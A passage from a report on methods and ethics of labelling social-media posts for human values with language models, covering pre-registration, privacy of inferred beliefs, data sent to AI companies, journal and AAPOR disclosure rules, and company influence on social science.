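| Configurations tried | Three models with two prompts each, on 300 pilot posts outside the corpus; all six results attached |
| Human labels | 500 random posts from each group; two coders who can't see the model's labels; a third settles disagreements |
| Analysis | Difference between the two shares, corrected with the human labels, with a 95% interval |
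| Minimum usefulness | If human and model labels correlate below .5, use the human labels alone |
| To add afterwards | Dates of labelling, unusable replies, and any change to the plan with the reason |
| Access | Code, prompts and labels public; text of posts available only under a confidentiality agreement |

*A Methodological Guide* recommends deciding in advance how closely the model must agree with people, based on what the study needs. The cut-off in the table, a correlation of .5, follows from the formula for the effective number of labels. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of model labels would help no more than adding a third more human labels, a gain that may not justify the added complexity.

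A team using a company's model should also name a replacement in case the company withdraws the first one. If that happens partway through labeling, the team should relabel the whole corpus with the replacement, because a change of model can look like a change in people's values.

Registration can't stop a dishonest team from trying fifty prompts beforehand and reporting only six. Thomas and colleagues propose registering a study for a model that doesn't exist yet, which would prevent this but require a short wait.

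### What a value label can reveal

Suppose a woman in a small Russian town posted in March 2022, "Every mother's son deserves to grow old," without mentioning the invasion of Ukraine. A model labels the post as universalism, and the dataset lists that label with her age and town. A reader might conclude that she opposes the war, an opinion she never stated and may not hold. Repeated posts about meatless meals in spring could expose someone's religion in the same way.

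Milkova and Rudnev replaced the user IDs in their VKontakte data with scrambled codes and removed usernames, phone numbers and bank card numbers. They still didn't release the posts, because Russian authorities were bringing criminal cases over social media posts. They were right to withhold them. The team had also collected details such as age, city and education where available, and scrambling an ID doesn't hide someone whose exact words can be found with a search engine. A published dataset would also have preserved posts that users later deleted out of fear.

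The team released the trained classifiers. This doesn't directly expose any of these users, but anyone could use the classifiers to sort strangers' accounts by the values they express. Since the main classifier often disagreed with the experts, wrong labels would put many people under suspicion.

Milkova and Rudnev judged that their project did not need ethics committee review because the posts were public and they had no contact with the users. US federal research rules similarly exempt much research on publicly available information. But people who post publicly only give researchers permission to read their posts. They have not agreed to appear in a database of inferred beliefs, and may have expected only a few friends to see what they wrote.

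European Union law is stricter. The General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to personal data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this includes data that reveal them indirectly. An exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves could cover an openly stated opinion, but is unlikely to cover one that a model inferred from a remark about mothers and sons. A separate exception for research requires safeguards, such as collecting no more data than the study needs.

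*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) presents recommendations written for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). It argues that consent, data protection and risk assessment must take account of what AI can infer about people and how others might reuse the data.

### Sending posts to a company

Using a company's model creates another copy of the text outside the researchers' control. GPT-4 labelled 20,000 of the VKontakte posts, so their text went to OpenAI. The company's terms determine how long it keeps the text, and a court might order it to hand over what it has. The added risk may be small for public posts, but sending interviews to a company can break a promise made to the participants.

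In 2024, Törnberg advised researchers not to label text through chatbot websites, which often keep the text and use it for training, and not to send confidential material to OpenAI's models by any route. Terms have changed since then, so a team should check whether the current contract lets the provider store the text, train on it or give staff access to it. Using an open-weight model avoids the problem only if the team runs it on its own computers rather than through a hosting company.

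Keeping complete records conflicts with protecting privacy. Every labelling prompt contains the post to be labelled, so a full log of prompts is also a full copy of the corpus. *A Methodological Guide* advises researchers to review logs for sensitive material and remove it before release. It also warns against publishing data and labels before the labelling is finished, because they could end up in a model's training data.

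A reasonable compromise is to publish the labels under random ID numbers and let approved researchers read the posts in a secure setting. Anyone could recalculate the results, but only the approved researchers could judge whether a post expresses tradition. Even without the text, labels can identify someone if they come with enough detail, such as an exact time and a small town. Besides the labels, the public file should therefore include only the group and other broad categories that the analysis needs.

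### What journals and pollsters require

Rothschild and colleagues recommend a short list of required disclosures and a longer list for studies that others may want to reproduce. As of May 2026, AAPOR members had not yet voted on adding the required list to the association's code. The *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS) updated its policy in August. The table compares the rules for studies that label posts with a model.

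| | AAPOR, required | AAPOR, longer list | AJPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's task and how people checked it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model version and dates of use | No | Yes | When available |
| Prompts | No | Exact text preferred | Not mentioned |
| Settings and number of runs | No | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Other configurations tried | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A few sentences can meet AAPOR's minimum, and many survey companies use commercial tools that hide the model's details. But a reader who learns only that "AI" labelled the answers and that staff checked some of them can't repeat the work. Rothschild and colleagues urge journals to require the longer list. They also say researchers should not describe simulated respondents as participants, or call a study based on them a poll or survey.

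The AJPS policy covers any use of AI that involves data or analysis, however minor, and the journal can reject a paper for failing to disclose it. In April, *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* (Reiter and Berinsky, 2026) called labels such as "ChatGPT" insufficient. Authors who did not know the exact version had to say so and identify the model as closely as they could. The August wording is weaker because it asks for the version "when available", but a study that measures values should still follow the April rule.

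None of these rules requires researchers to list the configurations they tried, although such a list would help readers detect LLM hacking. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera do ask researchers to summarize the prompt variants they tested.

### Why few sociologists trust disclosure

In November 2026, *Sociological Science* published a survey by Oscar Stuhler, Marshall Taylor and colleagues, *Is it Okay to Use Generative AI in Sociological Research?* It found that 82.2% of sociologists support journals requiring disclosure statements on generative AI, but only 22% trust such statements. If both figures refer to the same respondents, at least 60% support requiring the statements but don't trust them.

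This is less contradictory than it seems, because a rule lets a journal punish authors who break it even if readers can't tell which statements are honest. Sociologists also disagree about which uses of AI are acceptable. For example, 40% consider it unacceptable to generate an article's outline with AI, while 34% consider it acceptable without disclosure. An author in the second group may see little wrong with not disclosing it. The survey covered 19 practices across the research process, so the low level of trust may not apply equally to statements about labelling, which a journal can check against saved outputs.

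Low disclosure rates give readers some reason for doubt. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that 70% of 5,114 journals had AI policies, but only 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed using AI. Many of those papers may not have used AI, so the figure doesn't show how many authors broke a rule. Their study was also about AI-assisted writing, which authors can leave unmentioned more easily than the method that produced their data.

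Authors may have a reason not to disclose that they used a language model. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) describes an experiment in which 402 Americans judged a researcher who delegated part of a project to either a language model or a PhD student. Participants trusted the researcher less and expected less accurate work when the researcher used a model. They were not told how the researcher had checked the output, so a disclosure that reports the checks might reduce trust and expected accuracy less.

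Mirończuk mainly argues that even an honest disclosure shows only that the authors used a model, not that they can justify the resulting claims. A sociologist could name the model, publish the prompt and still not know why the model labelled a post about fasting as tradition rather than conformity. Authors who have read and labelled a sample themselves should be able to defend that label.

### Company influence on research

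In September 2026, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and James Evans argued in *The New York Times* that AI companies increasingly shape academic research. *How should social science think about AI?* (Farrell, 2026) recounts their point that the Trump administration had cut federal funding for social science while private money for some AI-related work had soared. Many social scientists have moved to AI companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic are promising large sums for research on the transition to an AI-based economy. The essay accepts that some people at these companies care about the public interest, but argues that the companies want to smooth this transition more than to question it.

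Research on values also depends on these companies in other ways. They decide when to withdraw a model and which outside teams may study their chatbots' conversations. They also help set standards. One of the two chairs of the AAPOR group works at Microsoft Research, and another member works at Meta. The group still asked companies to reveal more about their systems, so the rules were not the ones that would suit its members' employers best.

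But company tools such as GABRIEL also let researchers study far more text than they could afford to have people read. Rainey (2026), in *On AI for Quantitative Social Science*, argues that AI agents, which can write and run code on their own, can also make research more careful. In one case, a paper gave the variance of a distribution as 2, but the software treated the 2 as a standard deviation, which made the variance 4. Rainey considers such errors nearly impossible for people to find but says a model will almost always detect them. Agents can also document each step of an analysis, which would make many of the records described above easier to keep. Rainey worries that easier analysis will tempt researchers into projects that aren't worth doing.

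Farrell's account gives good reasons to worry about who chooses the questions, but it doesn't show that company money has changed a particular finding. Funding can distort a field even if every published result is correct. For example, a company might pay for a study of the values its chatbot expresses in twenty languages, while nobody pays native speakers to check the labels. Open-weight models only partly reduce researchers' dependence on companies, since companies make most of them. Public funding for human labels would help more, because researchers could use the labels to test any company's model, including the ones that replace GPT-5.
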